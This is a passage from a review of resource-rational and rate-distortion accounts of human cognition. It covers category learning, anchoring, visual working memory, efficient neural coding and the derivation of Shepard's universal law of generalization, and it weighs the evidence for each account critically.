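Lieder and Griffiths replied that channel capacity could provide a common way to describe limits on what the mind represents, but that other limits concern how much computation it can do with a representation. They prefer to model specific operations and the time these take, and they require evidence for each assumed limit. The gambles support their point that time and information are different constraints. But Bates, Sims and Jacobs are right that freedom to choose the constraint makes a theory harder to test. Lieder and Griffiths concede that incomplete knowledge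 of people's limits can make resource-rational models hard to falsify in practice.

### Sorting things into clusters

Studies of category learning show what can happen when researchers take computational limits seriously. Anderson treated category learning as a way to predict unseen features. For example, someone who has seen several insects might group similar ones and use the groups to predict whether a new insect will sting. The ideal learner considers every possible grouping and weights each by its probability. Ten insects can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and the number grows rapidly as insects are added.

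Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2006), in *A More Rational Model of Categorization*, set out the model. After i objects, the probability (before looking at its features) that the next object belongs to an existing cluster with n members is

c · n / (1 − c + c · i)

and the probability that it starts a new cluster is

(1 − c) / (1 − c + c · i)

where c is the probability that any two objects belong together. Suppose c is one half, and the learner has put two black insects in cluster A and a yellow one in cluster B. The next insect has a 50% chance of belonging to A, a 25% chance of belonging to B and a 25% chance of starting a new cluster. If it turns out to be black, the model's rule for features changes these chances to 64%, 14% and 21%.

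Anderson proposed that people avoid the huge sum by committing to the most probable cluster each time, so this learner would put the insect in A and never reconsider. Sanborn and colleagues objected that nothing guarantees the quality of this shortcut, and suggested a particle filter, which keeps a limited number of complete groupings, called particles. When a new object arrives, the filter extends the groupings at random, in proportion to their probabilities. With a single particle, the learner puts the black insect in A 64% of the time, in B 14% of the time and in a new cluster the rest of the time. With more particles, its predictions get closer to the ideal.

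Sanborn and colleagues tested the methods on an experiment in which people learned six objects, each with four two-valued features and a category label. Six objects can be grouped in only 203 ways, so the ideal answer could be computed exactly. A filter with 100 particles came close to it. When c was 0.25, Anderson's shortcut matched people's ratings of test objects better than the ideal answer did (correlations of 0.88 and 0.79). When c was 0.75, the shortcut's correlation fell to 0.43, compared with 0.66 for the ideal answer and 0.61 for the particle filter. These results show that the shortcut's predictions depend heavily on c, but they don't show that people use particles.

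Stronger evidence came from the order in which people see objects and from differences between individuals. Icard (2014), in *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis*, reports follow-up work by Sanborn and colleagues in 2010, in which a filter with one particle and Anderson's shortcut both matched the effect of order on people better than a filter with 100 particles. Only a filter with few particles also predicted that different people would group the same objects differently, as they do. Anderson's shortcut did not, because it assigns every black insect in the example to A.

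Icard then asked whether using so few particles could be rational. He scored each program by its cost-adjusted fitness, which is its expected payoff minus its expected computing cost. In simulations, artificial learners saw some objects and predicted a hidden feature of a new one, earning 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table gives their average payoffs before subtracting computing costs, with c at 0.5. The simple learner guesses if an object is unfamiliar and otherwise gives the most common past answer for that object.

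| Learner | 3 features, 3 objects | 5 features, 8 objects | 3 features, 30 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner | 0.561 | 0.555 | 0.654 |
| Anderson's shortcut | 0.601 | 0.626 | 0.656 |
| 1 particle | 0.573 | 0.603 | 0.625 |
| 2 particles | 0.596 | 0.623 | 0.629 |
| 5 particles | 0.606 | 0.626 | 0.642 |
| 10 particles | 0.608 | 0.640 | 0.662 |

A second particle adds 0.023, 0.020 or 0.004 to the payoff. In a passage that Fleig-Goldstein quotes, Icard concludes that a second particle is worth having only if using it takes away less than 1–2% of a unit of utility, where one unit is the difference between a right and a wrong prediction. If using it takes away more than that, a learner with one particle is making good use of limited resources.

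But nobody measured how much effort a particle takes. The simulations show how much it would have to take for people's behavior to be optimal, but not that the behavior is optimal. Anderson's shortcut also beat the single particle in all three settings, by two or three percentage points. Icard suggests that computation in the brain is naturally noisy and that removing the noise takes effort, so choosing at random may be easier than always choosing the most probable cluster. That is plausible, but that effort is also unmeasured. After 30 objects the simple learner did better than five particles, and it presumably needs much less computation. Which program counts as optimal therefore depends on which ones the researcher thought to include.

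### Stopping an adjustment early

People's numerical estimates tend to stay too close to the number they start from. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made this anchoring bias famous in 1974 as one of several departures from rational judgment. Lieder (2020) argues that the bias reflects a rational use of limited time, contrary to the common view that it shows people to be fundamentally irrational.

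The idea that anchoring can be rational goes back to *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012), which models estimation as a chain of small random adjustments to an initial guess. In the model, the mind accepts or rejects each adjustment by a rule that, after enough steps, makes the guesses follow the probabilities an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign. Early guesses still depend on the starting point, but they are often accurate enough that someone whose time is valuable may do best to stop while the answer is still biased.

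As a simplified example, suppose someone estimates how many days Mars takes to orbit the Sun by starting from the Earth's 365 and adjusting upward. The answer is 687, so the initial gap is 322 days. Each adjustment closes a fifth of the remaining gap on average. The person loses one point for every ten days of error and one point for the time each adjustment takes. The first adjustment saves about six points, but later ones save less, while the time penalty for each stays the same. The ninth is the last one worth making, and it brings the estimate to about 644 days. If the time penalty is two points per adjustment, only six are worth making, and the estimate ends at about 603 days. If the error penalty doubles instead, twelve are worth making, and the estimate reaches about 665.

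In each case the best strategy leaves a bias toward the starting point. The bias also depends on where the person starts. Nine adjustments from a starting guess of 200 days lead to about 622 days instead of 644.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested the predictions about costs in two experiments. People adjusted less when time was more expensive and more when errors were more expensive, whether they came up with the starting number themselves or the experimenter provided it. Earlier studies had found that paying people for accuracy reduced the bias only when they generated the starting number themselves, and Fleig-Goldstein reports that the model can also reproduce this contrast.

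The experiments show that people respond to costs in the right direction, which is evidence against a fixed habit of adjusting too little. They are weaker evidence that people stop at the best point, because a person who always made half the optimal number of adjustments would also make fewer when time became expensive. To distinguish this person from someone who stops optimally, researchers would have to know how long an adjustment takes and how much it improves the estimate, and then compare the bias that optimal stopping predicts with the bias in people's answers.

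### Finding the best heuristic

One objection to this approach is that working out how to think also takes time and effort. Choosing the best heuristic for the gambles required its own calculation. A person might have to decide whether that calculation was worth doing, then whether that decision was worth making, and so on without end.

Lieder and Griffiths answer that people rarely have to solve the problem themselves. Through evolution, childhood development and learning, people already have good heuristics for most decisions and only have to use them. They sometimes need to choose among strategies, but they can use a heuristic for that too. So even a resource-rational person will sometimes overthink and sometimes decide too quickly.

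A simulation by Icard supports part of this answer. Seven simulated agents each drew a fixed number of random samples from their model of a situation before every decision, with a deduction from their earnings for each sample. An eighth used a crude rule, drawing fifteen samples when the deduction was very small, one when it was very large, and two, four or nine in between. Over 100,000 runs, the best fixed strategies earned 67.4 on average. The agent with the rule earned 68.5, even with the deduction for an extra sample each time it used the rule. Deciding how much to think can therefore improve the net result without leading to an endless regress. But Icard wrote the rule, so the simulation doesn't show how a mind would acquire one.

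Learning can supply a rule in simple cases. For the lines that averaged 20 cm, the best estimate was 10 cm plus half the remembered length, a formula that can be used without knowing Bayes' theorem. Icard simulated an agent that learned the two numbers in such a formula from feedback alone. When it learned in small steps, it eventually performed as well as the full Bayesian calculation, but only after about 100,000 trials, or about 35 eight-hour days at one trial every ten seconds. With larger steps, it did reasonably well after ten trials but stopped improving before it reached the optimum.

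For harder problems, the reply has to deal with computational intractability. A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows so quickly with its size that no physical process could finish in realistic cases. Lieder and Griffiths cite the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij for the point that the problems people supposedly solve are often intractable to solve exactly, and they add that deciding optimally how to decide is even harder. They use this to explain why people can't be expected to choose the best strategy every time, but it also creates a difficulty for their answer to the regress. That answer leaves the search to evolution and learning, which are themselves physical processes with limited time and so can't solve an intractable problem either.

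The work of finding the best plan can grow quickly with the number of gambles. Suppose a look reveals only whether a gamble is good or bad. Each gamble is then unseen, known to be good, or known to be bad, so seven gambles give 2,187 possible states of knowledge. A computer can find the best plan by working backward through all of them, but 40 gambles give about 10¹⁹ states. If the gambles are independent and alike, a simple stopping rule avoids this work, but many real decisions lack that structure.

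Intractability means that enough time and selection are not guaranteed to lead to the optimum, but it does not prove that evolution failed. It concerns the hardest cases of a general problem, while evolution only had to find good heuristics for particular brains in particular environments, and some of those cases may have been easy. Lieder and Griffiths accept that the processes of adaptation are themselves limited, so they do not expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational. That leaves the claim that people come fairly close, but the theory does not specify how close.

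In another commentary on their article, Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin objected that crediting evolution and development with the solution avoids the question of how the mind uses these strategies. They also described a way to study that question. Six- and seven-year-olds often fail to combine what they see with what they have learned as well as adults do, but when the researchers simplified the task, children of that age did as well as adults. Their earlier failures may have come from the demands of the task rather than a poor method.

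Learning is the more testable part of the answer, and the evidence so far supports it. Lieder and Griffiths report that people's strategies become closer to resource-rational as they gain experience with a new environment. If so, it is safest to assume near-optimal thinking in tasks that people have practiced often with clear feedback, and much less safe to assume it in decisions they make only once or twice in their lives.

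## Perception and visual memory as limited channels

If practice brings people close to the best use of their limited capacity, the effect should appear in perception and short-term memory, because people judge sizes, sounds and directions all day and often find out quickly when they are wrong. Psychologists have also measured capacity in bits more often in these areas than in any other.

### Naming tones

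In an absolute identification task, a person learns a label for each of several stimuli, such as tones of different pitch, and then labels them one at a time. In 1956 George Miller gathered the results of such experiments and treated each person as a channel from stimuli to answers. Listeners never confused tones when there were only two or three, but they often did when there were five or more. As the number of tones rose from two to fourteen, the information in the stimuli rose from 1 bit to 3.8, but the information the answers carried about the tones leveled off at about 2.5 bits, enough to identify about six tones without error.

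People's judgments conveyed at most 2.3 bits of information about loudness, 1.9 about the saltiness of water and 3.25 about the position of a pointer between two marks. For pitch, changing the range of tones by a factor of about twenty had little effect on the limit. This fits a limit in bits better than a fixed amount of blur, which would let people distinguish more tones in a wider range.

The amount of information people can transmit depends on the task. When listeners judged loudness and pitch together, they transmitted 3.1 bits, more than for either alone but well below the 4.8 bits of the two added together. When sounds differed in six ways, listeners transmitted 7.2 bits. None of these figures is a person's channel capacity, and many psychologists later lost interest in the concept.

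A ceiling on bits also doesn't show whether people use those bits well. *Rate-distortion theory and human perception* (Sims, 2016) compared people's answers in such a task with the rate-distortion curve. When every wrong label counted as a loss of 1, people fell short of the optimum.

A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose someone has to name eight equally common compass directions, gets 60% of them right, and otherwise names one of the two neighboring directions. These answers carry 1.63 bits. If every error has the same loss, a channel with that rate could be wrong on only 22% of trials instead of 40%. The person is using bits to keep errors small, which this loss function doesn't reward. If instead naming a neighbor has a loss of 1 and any larger error is unacceptable, the same answers lie exactly on the optimal curve.

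Sims then gave each stimulus an adjustable position, called an anchor, and made the loss depend on the anchors. This model matched people's answers almost perfectly. With so many adjustable numbers, the match is weak evidence of efficiency, since a loss chosen after seeing the data can make many patterns of error look optimal. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* takes a similar approach to human and machine vision. It treats each system's table of confusions as a channel and infers the losses that best explain the errors. Because it assumes the channel is optimal, this method can reveal differences between systems but can't show that either one is efficient.

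The ceiling in absolute identification may instead come from the way people compare stimuli, rather than from a narrow channel for each stimulus. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, argue that people judge stimuli relative to one another instead of matching each one to a stored absolute value. According to *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, studies of these tasks often examine how one trial affects the next. A channel that depends only on the current stimulus would not produce such effects.

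### A memory for arrows

Sims and colleagues applied rate-distortion theory to visual working memory in two experiments, each with 14 people. In the first experiment, each person saw one, two, four or eight colored arrows for half a second. After a half-second blank, one arrow reappeared, rotated by 2.5 to 40 degrees, and the person had to say which way it had turned. The second experiment used the same design with lines that became longer or shorter. Each person completed 3,584 trials over four days. The arrows' directions had a standard deviation of 15 degrees on two days and 60 degrees on the other two.

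In the model, the eye first adds some noise to each direction, and memory then adds more. If memory gives an arrow R bits, the variance of the noise it adds is

σₑ² = (σ_w² + σₛ²) / (2²ᴿ − 1)

where σ_w is the standard deviation of the arrows' directions and σₛ that of the noise from the eye. As with the 24 cm line, a Bayesian calculation then pulls the noisy memory toward the average, which makes the best possible use of the bits.

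Suppose the eye's noise is 5 degrees and memory has 4.5 bits in total, both close to what Sims and colleagues later estimated. If memory divides the bits equally, it adds noise with the following standard deviation.

| Arrows stored | Bits per arrow | Noise when directions vary by 15° | Noise when directions vary by 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.7° | 2.7° |
| 2 | 2.25 | 3.4° | 13° |
| 4 | 1.13 | 8.2° | 31° |
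| 8 | 0.56 | 15° | 55° |

The model therefore predicts that people will do worse with more arrows and with more varied ones. Both predictions held for arrows and for lines. Even with a single arrow to remember, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower on the high-variance days.

Sims and colleagues tested whether people did worse on high-variance trials because extreme directions or long lines are harder to see. They selected high-variance trials whose directions or lengths had the same distribution as on the low-variance days. People still did worse on these trials than on the low-variance days. Their answers were also biased toward the average, and more strongly when there were more items to remember.

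Accuracy alone isn't enough to calculate capacity in bits, because people also make mistakes when they see poorly, press the wrong key or guess. Sims and colleagues estimated all these sources of error together. In their best model, total capacity was 4.5 bits for arrows (95% interval 4.0 to 5.1) and 4.6 bits for lines (3.6 to 5.7). They regard these figures as lower bounds, because someone with a larger capacity who used it badly would make the same errors.

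When capacity was allowed to differ between conditions, the estimates did not clearly differ. A capacity estimate needs this kind of test, but this one wasn't very strict, because the estimation method assumed that the capacities for different conditions came from a common distribution, which draws the estimates together. As the table suggests, the results for one arrow also provide little evidence about memory, because the eye adds more noise than memory does.

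### Slots, shares and prices

Most earlier research described visual memory with either slot models or resource models. In slot models, memory stores three or four items, each with a fixed precision, and loses the rest. In the version that Sims and colleagues tested, spare slots can hold extra copies of an item, which makes the memory of it more precise. In resource models, memory divides a continuous resource among all the items on the screen. Neither kind of model predicts that people will remember a single arrow less precisely when the other arrows in the session vary more.

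Sims and colleagues built versions of the slot and resource models that measured capacity in bits, and these fit much better than the originals. The best model let the number of stored items vary from trial to trial, so that people sometimes remember many items roughly and sometimes a few precisely. It had neither a limit on items nor a rule that people store everything. On a score that penalizes complexity, where a difference of 10 points is strong evidence, the slot model in bits was worse than the best model by 270 points for arrows and 288 for lines. The resource model in bits was worse by 801 points for arrows and 461 for lines.

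One of the main pieces of evidence for slots had been a color-memory experiment in which precision fell as items were added but stopped falling at three. According to *Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound on Estimates of Memory Variability*, other studies have not widely reproduced this sharp plateau. Estimated memory variability does eventually level off, but the paper's neural-coding explanation requires no limit on the number of items.

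In these experiments, the best policy was to store every item. People did not always do so, but storing fewer items made little difference to accuracy. In simulations of the arrow task with the same capacity, storing everything gave 81.1% correct answers, and a memory with four slots gave 80.6%. It is therefore almost impossible to tell from a person's score how they divided their capacity, and a loss of half a percentage point gives them little reason to divide it differently.

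Sims and colleagues assumed a fixed budget of bits. In the model in van den Berg and Ma's (2018) *A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory*, the brain instead minimizes a weighted sum of the loss from errors and the neural activity needed to store items precisely. When there are eight items and the experimenter will ask about only one, each has a one-in-eight chance of being tested. Storing any one of them precisely is therefore less worthwhile than if it were the only item, so precision falls even without a fixed budget.

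If memory has a fixed amount of resources, the total used stays the same however many items there are. If people instead weigh accuracy against effort, the total can rise and then fall as items are added, and it may even be best to store only some of the items, or none. The effort model did well on data from nine experiments, both when the number of items changed and when some items were more likely than others to be tested. Van den Berg and Ma also found support for the prediction that the total rises and then falls. If they are right, a capacity estimated in one task partly reflects a choice about how much effort that task deserves, so researchers can't treat it as a fixed limit when judging performance in another.

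### Learning what to expect

People in both experiments on arrows and lines had a day or more with each distribution, but Bates and colleagues studied how memory adapts over a single half-hour session. The 324 online participants saw a picture of an artificial plant for two seconds and, after a one-second blank, judged whether a second plant was the same or had wider or narrower leaves. Leaf width ranged from 0 to 100. All widths were equally likely for a quarter of the participants, while the others saw widths clustered around 30, 50 or 75, with a standard deviation of 10.

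The groups did about equally well in the first trials, but those with clustered widths soon did better. To compare the groups on similar plants, Bates and colleagues matched each clustered group with a selection of trials from the group with evenly spread widths. On these trials the evenly spread group got 75%, 71% and 73% right, while the clustered groups got 84%, 81% and 78%.

Some of this advantage could come from guessing rather than better memory. When the leaves changed, they changed by 8 or 16 units, which often produced an unusual width in the clustered groups. Someone who forgot the first plant but knew the distribution could answer "different" whenever the second plant looked unusual, and be right about 64% of the time. With widths spread evenly, this strategy would barely beat chance. Sims and colleagues faced a similar problem with their arrows. They replied that even under a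 slot model, people would remember one or two arrows rather than guess, and the difference between low and high variance was still there with so few arrows.

Bates and colleagues also estimated what people had learned. The estimated averages were 31, 49 and 59 for groups whose true averages were 30, 50 and 75, and the estimated standard deviations were all around 20, twice the true value. People had adapted, but preparing for a range twice as wide as the real one wastes some memory capacity. They estimated capacity at 2.3 bits, but the model assumed it was the same in all four groups, so this experiment doesn't test whether capacity stays constant.

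Bates and Jacobs, in *Efficient Data Compression in Perception and Perceptual Memory*, connect such results to three principles that also govern the compression of music or pictures on a computer:

- Every physical system has a finite capacity, so some loss is unavoidable, and complex things are harder to remember accurately.
- An efficient code uses knowledge of what is common. Morse code, for instance, gives frequent letters short signals.
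- An efficient code keeps the details that matter most for the task.

They cite an experiment by Timothy Brady and colleagues as evidence for the second principle. People memorized pairs of colored circles, one inside the other, and their memory improved over a few hundred trials when certain colors tended to occur together. After the experimenters removed this pattern, performance fell to the level of people who had never seen it. A general increase in capacity would have persisted, so the improvement must have come from knowledge of the pattern.

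Bates and Jacobs note that researchers can compute the best channel exactly only for simple stimuli that vary in a few ways, such as leaf width. For whole images, they built an artificial neural network that learns an approximation of that channel from pixels and can learn to preserve the information a particular task requires.

### Maximizing information or minimizing loss

The third principle separates rate-distortion theory from the best-known theory of neural coding. In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that neurons represent their inputs as efficiently as possible and avoid repeating what other neurons already signal. In the usual form of this efficient coding hypothesis, neurons maximize information within limits such as a maximum firing rate, whereas rate-distortion theory treats information as something to minimize.

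The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* works out how a single neuron can convey the most information. If the neuron has a fixed number of distinguishable firing rates and little noise, it should use every rate equally often. Its response should therefore change quickly where stimuli are common and slowly where they are rare. In 1981 Simon Laughlin tested this on cells in the blowfly's eye. He measured how often different levels of contrast occur in the fly's natural surroundings and derived a response curve from these measurements alone, with no adjustable parameters. The cells' responses followed the curve closely.

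But the code that conveys the most information doesn't always produce the smallest error. For the bell-curve source with a standard deviation of 10 and a memory with four states, using every state equally often conveys the full 2 bits, with a typical error of 3.7. The memory that minimizes squared error uses the two outer states only about a third of the time in total. It conveys slightly less, 1.91 bits, but its typical error is 3.4. The outer states cover rare values, where errors can be large, so making those states narrower reduces the overall squared error even though common values are stored less precisely.

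The difference can be much larger when an important event is rare. In an example from the textbook, an animal meets a predator one time in a thousand, so knowing whether a predator is present provides only about 0.01 bits of information on average. A neuron that could signal just one thing would convey far more information by reporting which of two equally common smells is in the air, even if neither smell mattered to the animal. The textbook therefore treats information as a convenient stand-in for fitness, which is much harder to calculate.

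Many findings don't distinguish between the goals of maximizing information and keeping errors small. Deep Ganguli and Eero Simoncelli extended the information-maximizing account to populations of neurons and concluded that the number of neurons tuned to a stimulus should be proportional to how common it is. They approximated mutual information using Fisher information, which Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker showed can give an upper or a lower bound depending on the noise. Natural images contain more vertical and horizontal edges than slanted ones. More neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys respond most strongly to vertical and horizontal edges, and people distinguish these orientations more accurately. But a code designed to keep errors small would also favor common edges, though less strongly.

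To separate the effects of goals from those of stimulus frequency, an experiment has to change which feature matters while keeping the frequencies the same. Bates and colleagues did this in their second experiment. Their plants now varied in both leaf width and leaf angle, with all 121 combinations equally likely. First, 50 people learned to sort the plants into two species by width, and 51 learned to sort them by angle. Everyone then did a mixture of sorting trials and memory trials. In the memory trials, they judged whether two plants were identical. A code that depended only on frequencies would be the same for both groups.

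People who had sorted by angle were better at noticing changes in angle and worse at noticing changes in width than those who had sorted by width. Estimated total capacity was nearly the same in the two groups, at 4.2 and 4.1 bits, so in the model, the difference comes from which errors people treated as important. The inferred losses stretched differences in angle by about a quarter relative to differences in width in the group that sorted by angle, while the two were about equal in the other group.

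This favors a code that reduces losses, but the effect was modest. Each person did only 44 memory trials, and when Bates and colleagues fitted a simpler model to each individual, the difference between groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.034). The result also fits the simpler idea that people paid more attention to the feature they had been sorting by. Bates and colleagues accept this and suggest that memory may reallocate its capacity through attention.

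Other evidence suggests that this flexibility has limits. Sims and colleagues describe experiments from 2011 in which Weiwei Zhang and Steven Luck varied how precisely people needed to remember items. People did not respond by storing fewer items more precisely. They may be able to favor one feature over another without being able to choose how many objects to store.

The two goals may also apply at different stages. A cell in the eye contributes to nearly everything an animal does with vision, so it has no single task whose losses it could minimize, and it makes sense for it to convey as much information as possible. Memory for a particular plant, by contrast, can serve a specific purpose. The fly and plant results are consistent with this division, but they involve different species, different stimuli and very different measurements.

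### Neurons that could do it

None of this explains how a brain would find the best channel. Jakob and Gershman, in *Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory*, propose a circuit that could do this. Each neuron in a population stands for one possible remembered value, such as a color. The neurons compete so that only one fires at a time, and the value it stands for is the answer.

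The circuit follows the formula for the best channel, p(x̂ | x) = q(x̂) · exp(s · L(x, x̂)) / Z(x). A neuron receives more input when its value is closer to the stimulus, which corresponds to a smaller loss. This input is multiplied by a gain, which corresponds to −s. Each neuron's excitability depends on how often it has fired and corresponds to q, the overall frequency of its answer. Competition between neurons keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. The circuit raises the gain when it carries less information than its capacity allows and lowers it when it carries more.

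The bias toward frequent stimuli arises because the circuit learns which answers are common. The model also predicts that answers will be drawn toward the previous stimulus, as people's answers often are, because a neuron that has just fired becomes more excitable. Memory should get worse with more items or a longer delay, but improve with a longer pause between trials. The pause helps because capacity limits the average rate over time, and the circuit carries no information during the pause. Jakob and Gershman compared these predictions with human data, and confirmed a new prediction in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember a location before moving their eyes.

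The reviewers, whose comments *eLife* published with the paper, wanted the model fitted to data and compared with competing models, and they suspected that the examples had been chosen to suit it. In reply, Jakob and Gershman added comparisons with an earlier model of neural populations and with versions of their own model that lacked the adjustable gain or excitability. They denied choosing examples to suit the model and noted that similar papers had covered a narrower range of findings.

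One reviewer asked how a circuit could measure its own information rate, which it needs to set the gain. Jakob and Gershman suggested that the calcium level outside the cells might track this rate, since it falls when neurons are active and then recovers, but they did not model the process. Another reviewer doubted that neural activity carries over from one trial to the next, because it has usually died away by then, and thought short-term changes in the connections between neurons were more likely to cause the pull toward the previous stimulus. The model also does not explain how neurons maintain a memory during the delay.

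The most important comment for judging minds concerned capacity. To fit one experiment, the original version of the model needed a tenth of the capacity it needed for the others. Jakob and Gershman replied that the answers in that experiment were unusually noisy, perhaps because the task was harder or people were less attentive, and conceded that the adjustment was "obviously ad hoc". If inattention can lower capacity tenfold, an estimate from one experiment can't serve as the standard for another without an independent check on how hard people were trying.

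## The loss function and the law of generalization

A loss function fitted to people's answers can make their errors look optimal, as the work on naming tones showed. The same problem affects an explanation of the law of generalization, one of psychology's best-known regularities.

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law of generalization. Generalizing means treating a new thing like a familiar one, as when a bird that has eaten a poisonous butterfly avoids others that look similar. According to the law, generalization falls exponentially with distance in a "psychological space", a map on which things that seem alike lie close together. If it falls to half at one unit of distance, it falls to a quarter at two units and an eighth at three.

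Much of the evidence comes from identification tasks. For two stimuli a and b, Shepard measured generalization as

G(a, b) = √{ [ p(b | a) · p(a | b) ] / [ p(a | a) · p(b | b) ] }

where p(b | a) is the probability of answering b when the stimulus is a. G is 0 if people never confuse the two, and 1 if they can't tell them apart at all. To find the distances, Shepard used multidimensional scaling, a procedure that places stimuli on a map so that pairs people confuse more often lie closer together. The version he used relies only on the rank order of the confusions, so it doesn't assume an exponential curve. Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The generalized universal law of generalization*, list supporting data on speech sounds, the sizes of circles, and colors, the last from both people and pigeons.

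### Consequential regions

Shepard explained the law as a sensible inference about kinds of things. Shepard and Kannappan summarize the argument in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. A bird eats a poisonous butterfly, which belongs to a kind whose members occupy some region of psychological space. Shepard called this a consequential region. The bird knows that the region includes the butterfly it has just eaten, but not the region's size, shape or location. It has to estimate the chance that the region also includes the next butterfly.

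Suppose butterflies differ only in wing length, and the poisonous kind has wing lengths spanning a range of 2, 4 or 8 mm, each equally likely. The butterfly the bird ate is equally likely to have come from anywhere in that range. If the range is 4 mm wide, the chance that it includes a butterfly with wings 2 mm longer is one half. Averaged over the three widths, the chance is 42% for a difference of 2 mm, 17% for 4 mm and 8% for 6 mm. Each additional 2 mm reduces the chance to between 40% and 50% of its previous value, which is close to an exponential decline.

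Shepard found that nearly any reasonable assumption about the sizes of regions gives a roughly exponential curve, and that the assumption with the least prior knowledge gives an exactly exponential one. On this account, the bird may see that two butterflies differ and still decide that they are probably the same kind.

### From the best channel to the law

Sims, in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018), derives the law from limited capacity instead. The derivation starts with the formula for the best channel, p(b | a) = q(b) · exp(s · L(a, b)) / Z(a), and uses it for all four probabilities in Shepard's measure. Under the square root, the numerator becomes

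q(a) · q(b) · exp{ s · [ L(a, b) + L(b, a) ] } / [ Z(a) · Z(b) ]

and the denominator becomes

q(a) · q(b) · exp{ s · [ L(a, a) + L(b, b) ] } / [ Z(a) · Z(b) ]

The response frequencies q and the scaling factors Z are the same in both, so they cancel. Taking the square root leaves

G(a, b) = exp{ (s/2) · [ L(a, b) + L(b, a) − L(a, a) − L(b, b) ] }

If correct answers have no loss, the last two terms are zero. If mistaking a for b is also as bad as mistaking b for a, the first two are equal, and

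G(a, b) = exp( s · L(a, b) )

In the best channel for lines of 1 to 4 cm, computed earlier with exp(s) equal to one half, the cancellation removes a large asymmetry. The channel outputs 2 cm for a 1 cm line about 66% of the time, but 1 cm for a 2 cm line only 6% of the time. G is still one half, the value the formula gives for a squared error of 1.

The same example shows that this result differs from Shepard's law. For lines that differ by 2 cm, the squared error is 4, so G is 1/16, whereas an exponential decline with difference in length would give 1/4. The curve is exponential in the loss but Gaussian, or bell-shaped, in the difference in length. Getting Shepard's law requires the further assumption that loss is proportional to psychological distance.

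### Nine data sets and a free loss function

Sims applied the theory to nine published identification experiments on taste, two-dimensional shapes, vibration patterns on the skin, the stiffness of objects, loudness, musical timbre, color, spoken consonants and line length. For each, he estimated the loss function from the table of confusions and plotted generalization against it. The points fell almost exactly on an exponential curve, and the model also reproduced the confusions. In both cases the typical error was just over 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

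But here too, the estimated loss comes from the confusions it is supposed to explain. A theorem from engineering shows how serious this is. Gastpar, Rimoldi and Vetterli (2003), in *To Code, or Not to Code*, studied source-channel matching, in which a system needs no code to do as well as possible. Engineers usually start with a loss function and look for a good system. Gastpar and his coauthors took the source and channel as given and asked for which loss function the system was already optimal. Leaving aside degenerate cases, there always is one:

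L(x, x̂) = −c · log p(x | x̂) + d(x)

Here c is any positive number and d(x) is any function of the input. An output has a low loss if it makes the true input probable. The formula comes from using Bayes' rule to turn p(x̂ | x) into p(x | x̂) in the best-channel formula, then solving for L. Sims's claim concerns only the loss, but for the whole system to be optimal, the cost of each channel input must also match the channel in a similar way, unless the channel runs at full capacity.

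Suppose short and long lines are equally common, and someone calls short lines "long" 10% of the time and long lines "short" 30% of the time. The line is then short 75% of the time when they answer "short", and long 87.5% of the time when they answer "long". If c is 1, logarithms are to base 2, and d(x) is chosen so that correct answers have no loss, calling a short line "long" has a loss of log₂(75/12.5), or 2.6, and calling a long line "short" has a loss of log₂(87.5/25), or 1.8. This person's answers are therefore the best possible at their rate for anyone who minds the first mistake about 1.4 times as much as the second.

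Someone with the two error rates swapped would be optimal for the swapped losses. Someone who gave the wrong answer 80% of the time for both lines would be optimal for a loss function that rewards mistakes.

If a loss function can assign any number to each kind of error, adding stimuli adds as many adjustable numbers as error rates to fit. Ten stimuli allow 90 kinds of error, so the function has 90 adjustable numbers. It can match every confusion rate, and the exponential curve then follows by algebra. The fit would be stronger evidence if the loss were restricted beforehand. A symmetric loss, for example, can't produce error rates of 10% and 30% for two equally common lines.

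### Tests with something fixed in advance

Sims regarded other predictions as the key test, and they are less vulnerable to this objection. The first concerns an experiment by George Miller and Patricia Nicely, in which listeners identified consonants in six levels of white noise. On a logarithmic scale the exponential curve is a straight line with slope s, which is also the slope of the rate-distortion curve. Noise reduces the information that gets through, and the rate-distortion curve is flatter at lower rates, so generalization should fall off more gently as noise increases. Sims assumed that noise changes the rate but not how bad each confusion is. The measured rate then determines the slope at each noise level, with no free parameters, and the observed slopes closely matched the predictions.

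With only two equally common consonants and equal error rates, the error rate alone would determine both the information rate and the slope, so this prediction couldn't have failed. It could have failed with many consonants, because white noise might hide some differences between them long before others, and no single loss function would then fit all six levels. The test therefore supports the predicted link between rate and slope, though the loss function itself still comes from confusions.

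In the second test, the experimenter varied the losses. People identified tones that differed in loudness, gaining points toward a cash bonus for correct answers and losing points for errors. In one condition all errors had the same penalty, and in the other, overestimates had a larger penalty than underestimates. The losses Sims inferred were symmetric in the first condition and clearly asymmetric in the second. He still inferred them from the answers, but the payoffs determined in advance where the asymmetry should appear. This is good evidence that people's errors respond to the penalties for them.

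It is weaker evidence about perception, because a listener could hear every tone exactly as before and pick the quieter label when unsure. Shepard's measure can't show whether the hearing or the labeling changed, because it multiplies the two directions of confusion together and so is always symmetric. The distinction doesn't matter if the aim is to judge the whole path from tone to answer.

The third test involved no people. Sims compressed grayscale photographs with JPEG and treated each change in a pixel's brightness as a confusion. JPEG breaks an image into coarse and fine patterns and stores the coarse ones more accurately. This weighting is known from the algorithm, so Sims didn't have to infer the loss from the errors. Generalization between pixel values again fell roughly exponentially as the loss increased.

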